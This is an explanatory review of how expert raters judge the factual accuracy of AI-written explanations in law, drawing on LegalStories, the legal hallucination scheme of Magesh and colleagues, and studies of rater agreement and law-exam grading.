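# How experts rate the factual accuracy of AI-written explanations in law and other specialist fields

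## What an expert rating study is, and a typical example

In an expert rating study, people trained in a field, called raters, score explanations that a language model has written about that field. A language model is a computer program, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that produces prose in response to a written request. The explanations might cover a legal doctrine or a medical finding, and their intended readers usually lack the training to check them. Often an explanation has to convey the content of a particular document, called the source text, such as a statute, a judgment or an encyclopedia entry. The raters who judge the same explanation form a panel. The result is normally an average score for each quality the raters judged, including factual accuracy.

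### Why people do the judging

A computer can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing each answer with a key, but explanations have no such key. Two lawyers who explain negligence to a neighbor will write different paragraphs, and both may be right. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written answers in law, defines an open-text answer as free prose for which no answer key can list every acceptable text. In law, the results can differ as well as the wording, because lawyers can reach different results by defensible reasoning. German examination law forbids examiners to mark a defensible, consistently argued solution as wrong.

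For a long time, the usual way around this was to count words. Someone writes a reference text, and a program measures how many words and short phrases the model's text shares with it. ROUGE and BLEU are the best-known of these measures. They cost almost nothing to run, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Legal Summarization* (2025) found ROUGE in about 95 percent of the papers that proposed a method for summarizing legal texts. But a text can share nearly all its words with a true one and still be false. "The buyer must give notice within 30 days" and "The buyer must give notice within 90 days" score as nearly identical because they differ in only one word. A correct paraphrase in different words scores badly. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) lists factual accuracy and traceability to the source text among the things these measures don't capture.

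Evidence from law supports this. Nagl cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated with ROUGE at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In *CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024), four models wrote paragraphs of legal analysis after being given the text of the relevant cases. GPT-4o had the highest ROUGE scores but the worst result on a measure of unsupported citations (6.4, against 4.3 to 5.3 for the others). The model with the lowest single-word overlap had the best result on that measure. The gaps are small, and four models are too few to establish a rule.

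So researchers still use human raters. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, screened the papers from major language-technology conferences between 2023 and 2025 and found about 3,600 that dealt with longer generated texts. Roughly 1,900 of those used human evaluation. The share has been falling as more researchers use a second language model to score the texts, but people still have to check whether the second model scores well.

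### Scales, rubrics and agreement

Raters most often score a text on a Likert scale, an ordered set of answers, usually five, that runs from bad to good or from disagree to agree. *Text Generation* (2024), a literature review, gives the example of a scale from 1 for horrible quality to 5 for perfect quality. Such a scale is quick to use and easy to average, but the review notes that raters often give no reasons for their scores and do not mark the passage at fault. Without that information, a reader cannot tell why an explanation scored 4 for accuracy instead of 5.

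A rubric is more specific, listing the criteria the rater uses to score the text, often with points. For an explanation of the time limit on a lawsuit, a rubric might award one point for the correct number of years and another for naming the event that starts the clock. Researchers in medicine use both tools. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of health care studies, gives Likert scales and researcher-defined rubrics as its key examples of how raters record their judgments.

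A single rater is an unreliable basis for either, because experts differ. Nagl describes an experiment with 15 scripts from a German mock law exam, each graded by 15 or 16 people who had the model solution but no scheme for awarding points. The highest and lowest grades for the same script differed by an average of almost six and a half points on an 18-point scale. Studies therefore use panels, and careful studies also report how closely the raters agreed.

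Researchers measure how far raters agree with an agreement coefficient, a number that compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. The correction for chance matters because two raters who each give a 5 to nine texts in ten and a 4 to the rest, at random, will still agree on about four texts in five. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), six people with legal training judged how likely it was that excerpts of technical documentation complied with the European Union's AI Act. Three of them scored each excerpt from 1 to 5, and their coefficient was 0.651. The researchers called this moderate, and too low for strong conclusions. Even a high value would have shown only that the raters were consistent with one another, because all three could have overlooked the same mistake.

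### The LegalStories study

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined most of these elements in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling*. They asked whether short stories written by language models could help people without legal training understand legal doctrines. Their dataset, LegalStories, contains 294 doctrines from Wikipedia. They used the opening paragraph of each article as the doctrine's definition and as the source text for its story. For the ratings, they kept the 101 doctrines whose definitions were 100 to 200 words long, a length that suited a story of at most 500 words.

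OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA 2 wrote the stories. All three were current in 2023, but newer models have long since overtaken them, so the scores are now of historical interest. Each model received the name of a doctrine, its definition and a one-sentence request for a story that would simplify it. Because money was short, the team first compared the three models on a random sample of 20 doctrines, then had raters judge only the best one, GPT-4, on all 101.

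The raters came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit paid participants. They had to be native English speakers from the United States or the United Kingdom, have studied law, and have a record of satisfactory work on the site. Thirty-nine people took part, 26 from the UK and 13 from the US. The team divided the doctrines into batches of five and sent each batch to three raters, so the panel changed from one batch to the next and nobody rated the whole set.

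For each doctrine, a rater read the definition and scored its readability, then read the story and scored it on eight qualities, including relevance, completeness, factuality and how enjoyable it was. Every score used a five-point scale from very bad to very good, with a short description of what a 1 and a 5 meant. The rater then checked three multiple-choice questions that the model had written about the doctrine for faults, and scored those too. The estimated time on the consent form was about 30 minutes for the whole survey, or about six minutes for each of the five doctrines in a batch, which leaves hardly any time to look up the law.

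The basic design of this study was ordinary. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined the human evaluations at a large language-technology conference in 2019 and found that Likert ratings were the most common kind. Of the experiments that used them, 57 percent collected three ratings per item, and 69 percent tested 100 items or fewer.

GPT-4 came out ahead on all three of the qualities that matter most for accuracy:

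| Model and sample | Relevance | Completeness | Factuality (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 101 doctrines | 4.56 | 4.57 | 4.56 (0.69) |
| GPT-4, 20 doctrines | 4.52 | 4.58 | 4.52 (0.62) |
| GPT-3.5, 20 doctrines | 4.20 | 4.03 | 4.12 (0.69) |
| LLaMA 2, 20 doctrines | 4.40 | 4.15 | 4.10 (1.17) |

(In a version of the paper that counts 102 doctrines, GPT-4's factuality score is 4.57.) The standard deviation measures how widely the individual scores spread around their average. GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 had almost the same average factuality score, but LLaMA 2's scores varied much more. Eight of LLaMA 2's 20 "stories" were also plain-language definitions rather than stories.

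The raters also found GPT-4's stories more readable than the Wikipedia definitions (4.66 against 3.95). GPT-4's lowest score, 3.99, was for conciseness.

### What the ratings cost, and what followed from them

Judging GPT-4's stories and questions for 101 doctrines cost about $800, and judging those from the other two models, for 20 doctrines each, cost another $320 in total. Both come to roughly $8 per doctrine for three opinions. The raters earned $15 an hour. Legal experts told the team that writing one story and three questions from scratch would take at least half an hour, while reviewing a finished set and writing comments took them about six and a half minutes.

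Jiang and colleagues wrote that, because the ratings were high, the stories would go to participants without further expert review. If the quality had not been good enough, experts could have refined them first. The next stage was a randomized trial with 136 participants who had little or no background in law. It used ten of the doctrines and cost about $2,400. Seventy participants saw only the definitions, and the other 66 also saw GPT-4's stories. Everyone answered the multiple-choice questions.

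The stories helped non-native speakers of English. Their accuracy rose from 72 to 82 percent on questions about predicting the outcome of a new case, and from 69 to 85 percent on questions about a doctrine's limits. Native speakers showed no significant difference. This is decent evidence that the stories taught people something, but poor evidence that the stories were true. GPT-4 wrote the questions from the same definitions and stories, so if a story misstated the law and the question repeated the error, a participant who had learned the error would have scored a point for it.

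The study also used two "legal experts," both of whom had completed all or a good part of an American law degree. They answered and criticized the test questions for the 20 sampled doctrines, and read stories along the way but did not check or rate them. One question was whether a construction worker who removes a safety barrier beside a pit knew "with substantial certainty" that a colleague would fall in. GPT-4's suggested answer was that he did. One expert rejected this as wrong, and the team had the model rewrite the answer choices.

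The Prolific raters also found fault with the questions when given a checklist of possible defects, such as flawed reasoning or more than one right answer. On the 20 sampled doctrines, they reported no problem with GPT-4's questions in only 75 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the type of question, yet the same questions averaged more than 4 out of 5. Some of the listed defects were mild, such as a question being too easy, so the share of cases with a reported problem is not an error rate. The raters scored the stories without a checklist.

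Readers also can't tell how closely the raters agreed about the stories, because the agreement coefficients in the paper and its appendix cover only the answers that the two legal experts and GPT-4 gave to the test questions. Agreement between the two experts on those answers ranged from 0.68 to 0.86. For the story ratings, Jiang and colleagues give averages and standard deviations, but a standard deviation of 0.69 combines differences between stories with differences between raters. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 tasks in which researchers had people label or judge text, and found that papers often leave out agreement values, especially when the purpose was to evaluate a model.

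Some researchers would object to the scale. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024), a set of guidelines for studies of this kind, advises against Likert scores for anything that is not a matter of perception, and gives truthfulness as its example. It recommends extracting the facts from a text and verifying each one. Jiang and colleagues had 303 opinions on whether GPT-4's stories were factual, three for each doctrine, but no count of the false statements in them, so the average factuality score of 4.56 doesn't show how many errors the stories contained.

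## Deciding what the raters should judge

Raters can judge the content of an explanation on four criteria, which cover most of what can go wrong with it. Factual accuracy is whether its statements are true, including those about the law in force. Faithfulness is whether it contains only what the source text supports, even if the source text is wrong. Relevance is whether it addresses the concept or question the model had to explain. Completeness is whether it includes everything the reader needs from the source text or the law.

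An explanation can fail on any one of these and pass the other three. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, use an example that shows this well. Someone who loses a civil case in an American federal court normally has 30 days to appeal, but has 60 days if the United States or a federal agency is a party. Suppose a model has to explain these limits from a source text:

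| Criterion that fails | Source text | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | A website that wrongly gives the limits as 45 and 60 days | Repeats 45 and 60 days |
| Faithfulness | An article that mentions only the 30-day limit | Gives both limits correctly |
| Relevance | The full rule, which also covers criminal appeals | Gives both limits, then describes criminal appeals at length |
| Completeness | The full rule | Gives the normal limit of 30 days and leaves out the 60 |

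The unfaithful explanation in the table is better than its source article. But a rater who has only the article can't tell the true addition from an invented one, so additions need a separate check.

Separate scores also help the researcher decide what to fix, because a single "accuracy" score combines failures that have different remedies. If explanations are faithful to the source text but false, the researcher has to replace the source text. If they are unfaithful, the fault lies with the model or its instructions. If they are incomplete, they may just need a higher word limit.

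### When a faithful explanation is false

A legal source can be wrong in ways that a rater can't see from its text. It may have been mistaken from the start, or the law may have changed since it was written. Until the Supreme Court overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 2022, American courts used the standard from that case to test many abortion restrictions, asking whether they placed an "undue burden" on the patient. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an answer from Lexis+ AI, a commercial legal research tool, that still applied the old standard. The answer cited a real decision that no court had overturned, and relied on that decision's description of *Casey*. A rater who compared the answer with the cited decision might well have found nothing wrong.

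A source text can also be correct and current but govern a different case. If someone has lost a lawsuit against the Department of Veterans Affairs, an explanation that cites the 30-day limit relies on a real source on the right topic, but it is wrong because a federal agency was a party. The same problem arises when an explanation relies on another country's law. *Place Matters* (2025) tested models on the same legal scenarios set in different cities. According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), the error rate was 45 percent for Los Angeles, 55 percent for London and 61 percent for Sydney. The rates are old, since the models date from 2024, but they show why a rater needs to know which place's law to apply.

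The Wikipedia paragraphs used as source texts in LegalStories often don't state a date, and some don't state a jurisdiction either. Automatic checking has the same weakness. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) points out that FActScore, a well-known method for checking single statements, treats Wikipedia as the truth and doesn't account for whether a law is still in force.

Taranukhin and Shwartz say a legal statement has "warrant" if it meets five conditions that a lawyer can check: its source must exist, support the statement, apply in the legal context, be current on the relevant date, and have the legal status that the explanation gives it. The last condition rules out presenting a dissenting judge's opinion as binding law. To test their labels, they wrote 18 short answers to six questions by hand and labeled 42 statement-source pairs. They designed the questions so that citations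 would be real and on topic but often wrong for the case. The exercise shows that raters could apply the labels, but not how often real systems make these mistakes.

The easiest safeguard for a rating study is to have a qualified lawyer check each source text once, for a stated place and date, before rating begins. Raters can then accept as true anything an explanation takes faithfully from its source text, and they need to research only the additions. In LegalStories, the lawyer would have had to check 101 short definitions, and that one check would have covered the stories from all three models.

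### The chair story

One of GPT-4's stories in LegalStories contains several of these failures. It explains the substantial certainty doctrine in tort law, the law of civil wrongs. According to the Wikipedia definition, a court can assume that a person intended a result if the person "knew with substantial certainty the effect would occur." The definition gives the example of *Garratt v. Dailey*, a 1955 Washington State case about a five-year-old who moved a chair. The state's Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts to decide whether the boy had known with substantial certainty that the plaintiff would try to sit where the chair had been.

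In GPT-4's version, you are at a party and pull a chair away as a friend is about to sit on it. You didn't mean to hurt your friend, "but you knew there was a high chance it would happen." The story then gives the general rule that the law can hold you responsible for an outcome if you knew there was a high chance of it.

That threshold is lower than the one in the definition. American tort law generally treats knowingly taking a high risk as recklessness, and requires something close to certainty before it treats knowledge as intent. A person who speeds through a crowded market knows there is a high chance of hitting someone, but usually doesn't know that it is practically certain. The doctrine would cover that driver under the rule in the story.

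The mistake is easy to miss because the scene is a good example. If you pull a chair away from someone who is already sitting down, a fall is close to certain, so the doctrine could well apply. A rater who thinks about the scene may find the story accurate, but one who thinks about the stated rule should not. The story also correctly quotes the phrase "knew with substantial certainty" in its discussion of *Garratt v. Dailey*, so it contains both thresholds without indicating that they differ.

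The story also leaves out the central point of the definition, that the court assumes intent, and refers only to being responsible. It adds details about the real case that aren't in the definition, describing the plaintiff as an elderly woman who fell and was injured. These details may be true, but a rater would have to read the court's opinion to find out.

GPT-4 made the same mistake about the threshold in the test questions. In one, the suggested answer applies the doctrine to a person who "knew there was a high chance" of the outcome, so a participant who had learned the wrong rule would get the point. After a legal expert objected to the question about the construction worker and the pit, GPT-4 rewrote the answer choices but still explained the new answer as if being "aware of the high risk" were enough. Jiang and colleagues report that the experts approved every rewritten question.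 The experts were supposed to check the suggested answers and explanations too, but the lower threshold still appears in both published questions.

### Criteria that ask two things at once

The form on which the Prolific raters scored relevance, completeness and factuality would not have separated these defects.

Relevance was the clearest of the three. Raters had instructions to compare the story with the definition, and a 5 meant that the story directly addressed it.

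On the completeness scale, a 5 meant that the story was "comprehensive, accurate, and includes all relevant information." A 1 could mean either missing details or "providing inaccurate information." A story that covers everything but gets one point wrong doesn't fit any score. Some raters will give it a 5 for coverage, and others will take points off for the mistake. If raters take points off under both completeness and factuality, a single mistake lowers two averages.

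The factuality rating combined even more criteria. To earn a 5, a story had to be "factually accurate, supported by evidence, and free from misinformation and hallucinations." Truth and support are different, as the appeal deadlines showed, and the form did not specify what would count as evidence. The description of the lowest score also included misleading information, but a story can mislead by leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true. The form's example of an error was a wrong year or name. The chair story has the right year and case name, so a rater who followed the example could have given it a 5.

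The form had no question about faithfulness, yet Jiang and colleagues interpreted the high scores for relevance, completeness and factuality as showing that the stories reflected the definitions faithfully. The raters may have judged each story against its definition, since the definition was in front of them and they had little time to look anything up. But a rater who knew tort law could just as reasonably have judged the stories against the law, and the scores don't show which standard each rater used.

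Separate questions avoid most of this. The following set would work for LegalStories, and each question can have whatever answer scale the study uses:

| Question for the rater | What to compare the story with | Answer for the chair story |
|---|---|---|
| Does any statement conflict with the definition? | The definition | Yes, "a high chance" |
| Does any statement about the law or a real case go beyond the definition? | The definition | Yes, the woman's age, sex, fall and injury |
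| Is any statement about the law or a real case false, for the named place and date? | Statutes, judgments and textbooks | Yes, "a high chance"; the details about the woman need checking |
| Is any part about something other than the doctrine? | The name of the doctrine and its definition | No |
| Is anything missing that a reader needs to apply the doctrine? | The definition and the law | Yes, that the court assumes intent |

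Two of the questions mention only the law and real cases because the rest of a story, such as the party, is fiction and doesn't need checking. The wrong threshold still appears twice, under conflict with the definition and under falsehood, but this is now justified because it is both unfaithful to the definition and untrue. If Wikipedia had given the wrong threshold and GPT-4 had corrected it, the story would have conflicted with the definition without being false.

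Raters need more time to answer five questions than three, and the question about falsehood takes the longest because it requires research. A team with little money could ask only its best-qualified raters that question, or could ask it only about the additions if a lawyer has already checked the definitions.

### The scheme of Magesh and colleagues

The best-known scheme for judging AI-written legal answers, from Magesh and colleagues, rates whether an answer is true separately from whether its sources support it. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and put them to three commercial research tools and to GPT-4. The commercial tools used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model to write the answer. People with legal expertise coded every answer by hand.

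They first coded each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even if it had no bearing on the question. Off-point answers counted as refusals. For correct answers, they then judged whether the main legal statements had proper support. An answer was grounded if it cited relevant and applicable law, misgrounded if it cited a source that did not support the statement or did not apply, and ungrounded if it lacked a citation. For example, "yes" is the correct answer to whether the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage. It would be grounded if it cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right, but misgrounded if it cited *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning.

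The two codes together gave a final label:

| Correctness | Support | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Grounded | Accurate |
| Correct | Misgrounded | Hallucinated |
| Correct | Ungrounded | Incomplete |
| Incorrect | Not judged | Hallucinated |
| Refusal | Not judged | Incomplete |

Magesh and colleagues use some of these words in unusual ways. They counted an answer as correct even if it was only partly correct, which meant that it contained no false statements but left out something relevant or did not address the substance of the question. "Incomplete" refers to refusals and missing citations, so an answer that omits an important exception can still count as "accurate." The scheme therefore does not measure completeness in the sense used for the appeal deadlines.

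Magesh and colleagues also use "grounded" more strictly than computer scientists, who usually mean that an answer matches the documents the model received. They count an answer as misgrounded if it matches a document from the wrong jurisdiction. This is sensible for lawyers, who need law that applies, but the label can't show whether the search program found a bad document or the model misread a good one. In a separate analysis of the hallucinated answers, they found that a source that did not legally apply contributed to 23 to 38 percent, depending on the tool, and errors of reasoning contributed to 28 to 61 percent. An answer could have more than one cause.

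The rule that one false statement makes an answer incorrect is simple to apply, but it penalizes long answers. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which had the most hallucinated answers, also wrote the longest answers overall, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. A study that compares explanations of different lengths would need to account for this.

To test whether the written criteria were clear enough, a fourth person recoded 48 of the answers without seeing the original codes or talking to the other three. This person chose the same final label 85.4 percent of the time, which gave an agreement coefficient of 0.77, a good result for a legal task. The figure covers only the final label, so it doesn't show whether the coders agreed more about correctness or about support.

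### What the error rates mean now

The three commercial tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the questions. These rates are now out of date, since the team collected the answers between March and May 2024 and LexisNexis had already released a new version of its tool by the time the manuscript appeared in June. The definitions are less dated, but they are easily lost when others quote the rates. The 17 to 33 percent includes every answer with a false statement, as well as answers that cite real cases for things those cases do not support, but *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* describes it as the share of responses with fabricated citations.

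Later tests have measured other things. LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) describes an October 2025 study in which the company Vals AI compared three legal research products with ChatGPT and human lawyers. According to LLRX, the legal products were 78 to 81 percent accurate, ChatGPT 80 percent and the lawyers 69 percent. The shares of inaccurate answers aren't comparable with the 2024 hallucination rates, because an answer can be marked inaccurate for being incomplete. In 2024 Lexis+ AI was accurate on 65 percent of questions and hallucinated on 17 percent, and its remaining answers were incomplete.

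*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that researchers had built by combining two search methods with four language models. The questions were about the European Union's data protection law and a national civil code. Depending on the system, between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one statement that the reference material contradicted or did not support. GPT-5 with one of the search methods had the lowest rate, and a small Llama model had the highest.

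They also counted contradictions alone, because an unsupported statement may be true but a contradicted one is probably false. For one GPT-5 system, the rate on data protection law fell from 36 percent for contradicted and unsupported statements combined to 5 percent for contradictions alone. However, the two counts are inconsistent. On the civil code, half the systems have a higher rate for contradictions alone than for both categories combined, which is impossible if both counts used the same labels. Separating contradicted from unsupported statements is still worth copying, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

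None of these tests repeated the 2024 questions on the same products. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) found the same problem across research on legal AI, where studies lag behind the technology and measure different tasks.

### When lawyers disagree about the law

So far "accurate" has meant that a statement matches the law, which assumes that the law gives an answer. Sometimes it doesn't, because courts disagree or no court has decided the point.

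A narrower question often removes the difficulty. American federal appeals courts cover different regions, called circuits, and can reach opposite conclusions about the same statute. Magesh and colleagues included questions on these disagreements, but asked about the law in one named circuit so that a rater could look up the answer. An explanation for readers in a particular place can likewise be limited to the law that applies there.

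If the point really is open, accuracy has to mean that the reading is defensible and that the explanation doesn't present it as settled. Taranukhin and Shwartz label a statement "unsettled" when reasonable authorities conflict on it or no controlling authority exists. They also accept an argument for changing the law, even one that would probably lose in court, if the text states the current law correctly, marks the argument as an argument and discloses the authorities against it. This resembles the German examination rule against marking a defensible solution as wrong, but it also requires the text to tell the reader about the other side.

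An answer can be wrong because it calls settled law unsettled. Lexis+ AI answered that the Eleventh Circuit had not definitively decided which standard of causation applies when an employee claims retaliation for taking family or medical leave. Magesh and colleagues coded this as a hallucination, because a recent decision by that court settled the question and the conflicting cases were older rulings from lower courts. If raters did not count such errors, a model could score well by hedging every answer.

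Raters therefore need to answer two questions about a contested point. The first is which authority supports the explanation's reading. They need to name one because otherwise "defensible" could cover almost anything an advocate might argue. The second is whether the explanation makes the point look more or less settled than it is.

### Whether some criteria are easier to agree on

Comparing an explanation with a short source text ought to be easier than judging whether it is true, so raters should agree more about faithfulness than about accuracy. Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from outside law in *Unjamming Deferrals*. They built a chatbot that answers students' questions about postponing a university exam. Three raters scored its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2 for correctness and for groundedness, meaning how well the chatbot's policy documents supported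 them.

The raters agreed more about groundedness than about correctness, with agreement coefficients of 0.89 and 0.69. All three gave the same groundedness score to 90 percent of the answers they could rate on groundedness, but the same correctness score to only 56 percent. Many of the disagreements about correctness were between a 1 and a 2, which suggests the raters differed over how good an answer had to be to earn full marks.

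The difference nearly disappeared when the raters scored a second set of answers, from a version of the same model that ran at full numerical precision. The coefficients were then 0.66 for groundedness and 0.64 for correctness. The study doesn't describe the raters' training, and the team wrote the policies itself, basing them only loosely on those of a real university. "Correct" could therefore mean little more than agreement with the answers the team had written, whereas a lawyer would also have to find out which law applies and whether it is still in force. That extra work could make agreement on accuracy harder to reach in law, but a single combined coefficient, like the 0.77 in *Hallucination-Free?*, can't show whether it does. A study that asks about faithfulness and accuracy separately should report agreement for each.

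## Choosing the raters, training them and deciding how many are needed

The choice of raters depends on what the study asks them to judge. A careful reader without legal training can often see that an explanation contradicts a one-paragraph definition. But checking whether a statement about the law is true requires someone who knows the field, or who knows how to research it and has time to.

### What "expert" has meant in practice

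Researchers have used the word "expert" for people with very different training. The LegalStories raters were Prolific workers who said they had studied law, which could mean a finished degree or a few courses. They also needed an approval rate of at least 99 percent, which shows only that other researchers had accepted their earlier work, on any subject. The two people Jiang and colleagues call "legal experts" had more training but were not necessarily licensed to practice.

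Researchers who study law exam marking have usually set a higher standard for their markers. In the German experiment with 15 exam scripts, nearly all the markers had begun or finished a doctorate in law, or had earned at least the grade "fully satisfactory" in a state exam. An American study from the 1960s used professors who taught the course the exam covered.

Each credential is evidence of some kinds of knowledge and not others. The table is an inference from what the credentials require, not a measurement of how well each group rates:

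| Rater | Can usually judge | Often cannot judge without research |
|---|---|---|
| Platform worker who reports having studied law | Relevance, and plain conflicts with a short source text | Whether the law is current, and small errors in a legal test |
| Law student | The same, and doctrines from courses already taken | Recent changes, procedure and specialist fields |
| Person who has passed the bar | The main subjects of one jurisdiction, as they stood at the time of the exam | Specialist fields, and changes since the exam |
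| Practicing attorney | Current law and procedure in the attorney's own field and place | Other fields, and other places' law |
| Law professor | Disputed points, and whether a reading is defensible | Local procedure, and fields outside the professor's research and teaching |

Even practicing lawyers need time to look things up, as their 69 percent accuracy in the 2025 Vals AI test suggests.

Raters' specialty and jurisdiction have to match the explanations they rate. For example, LegalStories includes the doctrine of foreign equivalents, under which American courts and the trademark office translate foreign words before deciding whether they can be trademarks. A British rater could compare the story with the doctrine's definition, but would have had little basis for judging whether the story was true of American trademark law. Two thirds of the 39 raters were from the UK. If Prolific had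 picked each panel of three at random from all 39, 28 percent of the panels would have had no American member.

A rater's specialty can matter as much as the country they practice in. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) describes South Korea's fire-safety rules, which the government reorganized in 2022 by splitting one national code into two. Search engines often still rank pages with the old code first, because years of visitors have clicked on them. A Korean lawyer from another field who searched for the rule could easily check an explanation against the wrong code. The rules also refer to one another. For example, whether a story of a building counts as "windowless," which affects whether it needs sprinklers, depends on a definition of floor area in a decree under a different statute.

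A study should report each rater's degree, license, jurisdiction and field, and how the researchers verified them. A short entrance test adds better evidence of expertise. Candidates could judge five explanations from the relevant field, some of which contain mistakes that a specialist has confirmed.

### Experts and lay raters on the same explanations

Feustel, Rach and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI* (2025), compared experts with lay people directly, though not in law. They started with a system that predicted whether someone should get a loan or was at risk of diabetes, and that used fixed templates to answer questions about its predictions. An OpenAI model then wrote alternative answers to 20 of the questions. Nine AI specialists and 11 lay people scored both versions from 1 to 5. The averages for factual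 correctness were as follows:

| Raters | Template answers | Model's answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 4.54 | 3.82 | Below 0.01 |
| Lay people | 3.59 | 3.79 | 0.42 |

The experts clearly preferred the templates on correctness. The lay people leaned the other way, and the paper's abstract presents this as a reversal, but the lay people's result could easily be chance. Its p-value was 0.42, which means that a difference at least this large would appear about 42% of the time if the two kinds of answer were really equal.

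The two groups also gave the model's answers nearly the same average score. Most of the disagreement was about the templates, which the lay people scored almost a full point lower. The templates were technical and less polished, so the lay people may have marked down correct text because it was hard to read.

The best evidence that expertise helped comes from answers that explained a bar chart of how much each fact about a person had influenced the prediction. The designers had reversed the chart's axis to make it easier to read, and the model sometimes misread the direction of the bars. Experts gave these answers an average of 2.35, and lay people gave them 3.29. The instructions told everyone to use only the information provided and to treat any addition as incorrect, so the raters were judging faithfulness to that information rather than truth. Since the experts were not supposed to use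 outside knowledge, their advantage must have come from understanding the material better.

This is still weak evidence. Agreement on factual correctness was close to zero in both groups (0.02 for experts and 0.04 for lay people), even though the team calculated it from the three raters in each group who agreed most. A technical fault hid some of the charts, and the team had to find additional raters. The statistical test also treated about 125 expert ratings per version as independent, although only a handful of people produced them, which makes the p-value smaller than it should be.

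Chae and colleagues obtained much higher agreement from people without legal expertise. They had GPT-4o answer questions that the public had sent to South Korea's National Fire Agency. Two members of the research team then independently marked the answers as correct or incorrect. They could consult the agency's official answer and the relevant legal provisions, and their agreement coefficient was 0.88.

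The main difference is probably that these raters had an official answer to compare against. Specialists at the agency had already worked out which rules applied, so the raters only had to decide whether GPT-4o's answer matched. They also had two options instead of five, and they marked 28 percent of the answers incorrect, so there were many incorrect answers to agree on. Feustel's raters had the underlying data but no answer key. The comparison shows that people without a specialist's training can apply a specialist's answer consistently, but not that lay people are better raters than experts.

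Raters who compare answers with an agency's official answer also inherit its mistakes. If the agency had misread a rule, both raters would probably have approved an answer that repeated the error, and their agreement would have stayed high. When an answer goes further than the official one, the raters can check the extra material only against the provisions supplied. A study with little money could have specialists write the reference answers and check any additions, and have less specialized raters do the comparison.

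Lay raters can appear better informed than they are. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, had law professors grade 80 exam answers and compared their grades with those of two laymen. The laymen's average grade correlated at 0.63 with the professors' average, but a combination of the answer's length and the student's law school admission test score correlated slightly better, at 0.68, without anyone reading the answer. The laymen may have relied partly on length and other signs of a strong student. Such signs are less useful with AI-written explanations, because a false explanation can be as long and fluent as a true one.

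### Researchers who rate their own study

Researchers often do the rating themselves because they are available and already understand the criteria, but they may want a particular result. In the Korean study, Chae and colleagues relied on scores from an LLM judge, a language model that rated the answers, and checked those scores against ratings by two team members. High agreement between the judge and the team members therefore supported the researchers' own method.

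Members of one team may also share unwritten assumptions about what counts as correct. Two outsiders with only the written instructions might agree less often, so a coefficient of 0.88 between colleagues doesn't show that the instructions are clear.

As precautions, the team can fix the criteria before seeing any output, remove the models' names, and put the texts in random order. Someone from outside the team can rate a sample, much as Magesh and colleagues did with a fourth coder. Researchers can also limit their own part to preparing the form. In LegalStories, three team members examined 30 test questions to list possible defects, then left the rating to others.

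### How far a single expert can be trusted

Most of the evidence on how consistently legal experts score free text comes from student exams. Students' answers vary more in quality than AI-written explanations, and the markers grade legal skill as a whole rather than factual accuracy, so this evidence is only a rough guide.

In the study by Klein and Hart, 16 American law schools put the same one-hour question in their contracts exams. The professor at each school sent in five answers, and every professor then graded the full set of 80 on a five-point scale. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58. This figure, called an intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in grades that comes from real differences between the answers, as opposed to differences between the graders. The remaining 42 percent came from the graders. The reliability of the average of all the professors'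 grades was 0.96. (The abstract implies 16 professors, while Nagl counts 17, but the result is 0.96 either way.)

*The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) analyzed 79 answers from 16 schools to a common contracts question. It found that professors graded on more than accuracy, giving high grades to students who wrote about the major issues and argued both sides. An answer could presumably meet both criteria and still misstate a rule.

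*Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* ("A different grade every time," Hufeld 2024) is the original account of the German experiment. The 15 scripts came from a practice exam in administrative law that University of Munich students took after studying the subject for about eight weeks. Twenty-three markers each graded ten of the scripts, producing 230 grades. Hufeld deliberately gave them no marking instructions.

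The gap between a script's highest and lowest grades averaged 6.47 points out of 18, and for some scripts it was well above that. One script received a 2 from one marker and an 11 from another. Markers also disagreed about whether scripts had earned the four points needed to pass. Four scripts had failing averages, but 27 of their 61 grades were passes. Hufeld estimated that only 42 percent of grades would fall within one point of a typical script's average.

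Markers disagreed partly because some were stricter than others. Of the eight markers who graded the first ten scripts, the strictest gave an average of about 6 and the most lenient about 10. But even markers with similar averages disagreed about individual scripts. The reliability of a single marker was 0.62, 0.86 and 0.50 in the three groups, though all three figures are uncertain because there were few scripts. Nagl reports a similar single-rater reliability, 0.63, for three reviewers who graded a more recent set of German case solutions without seeing each other's grades.

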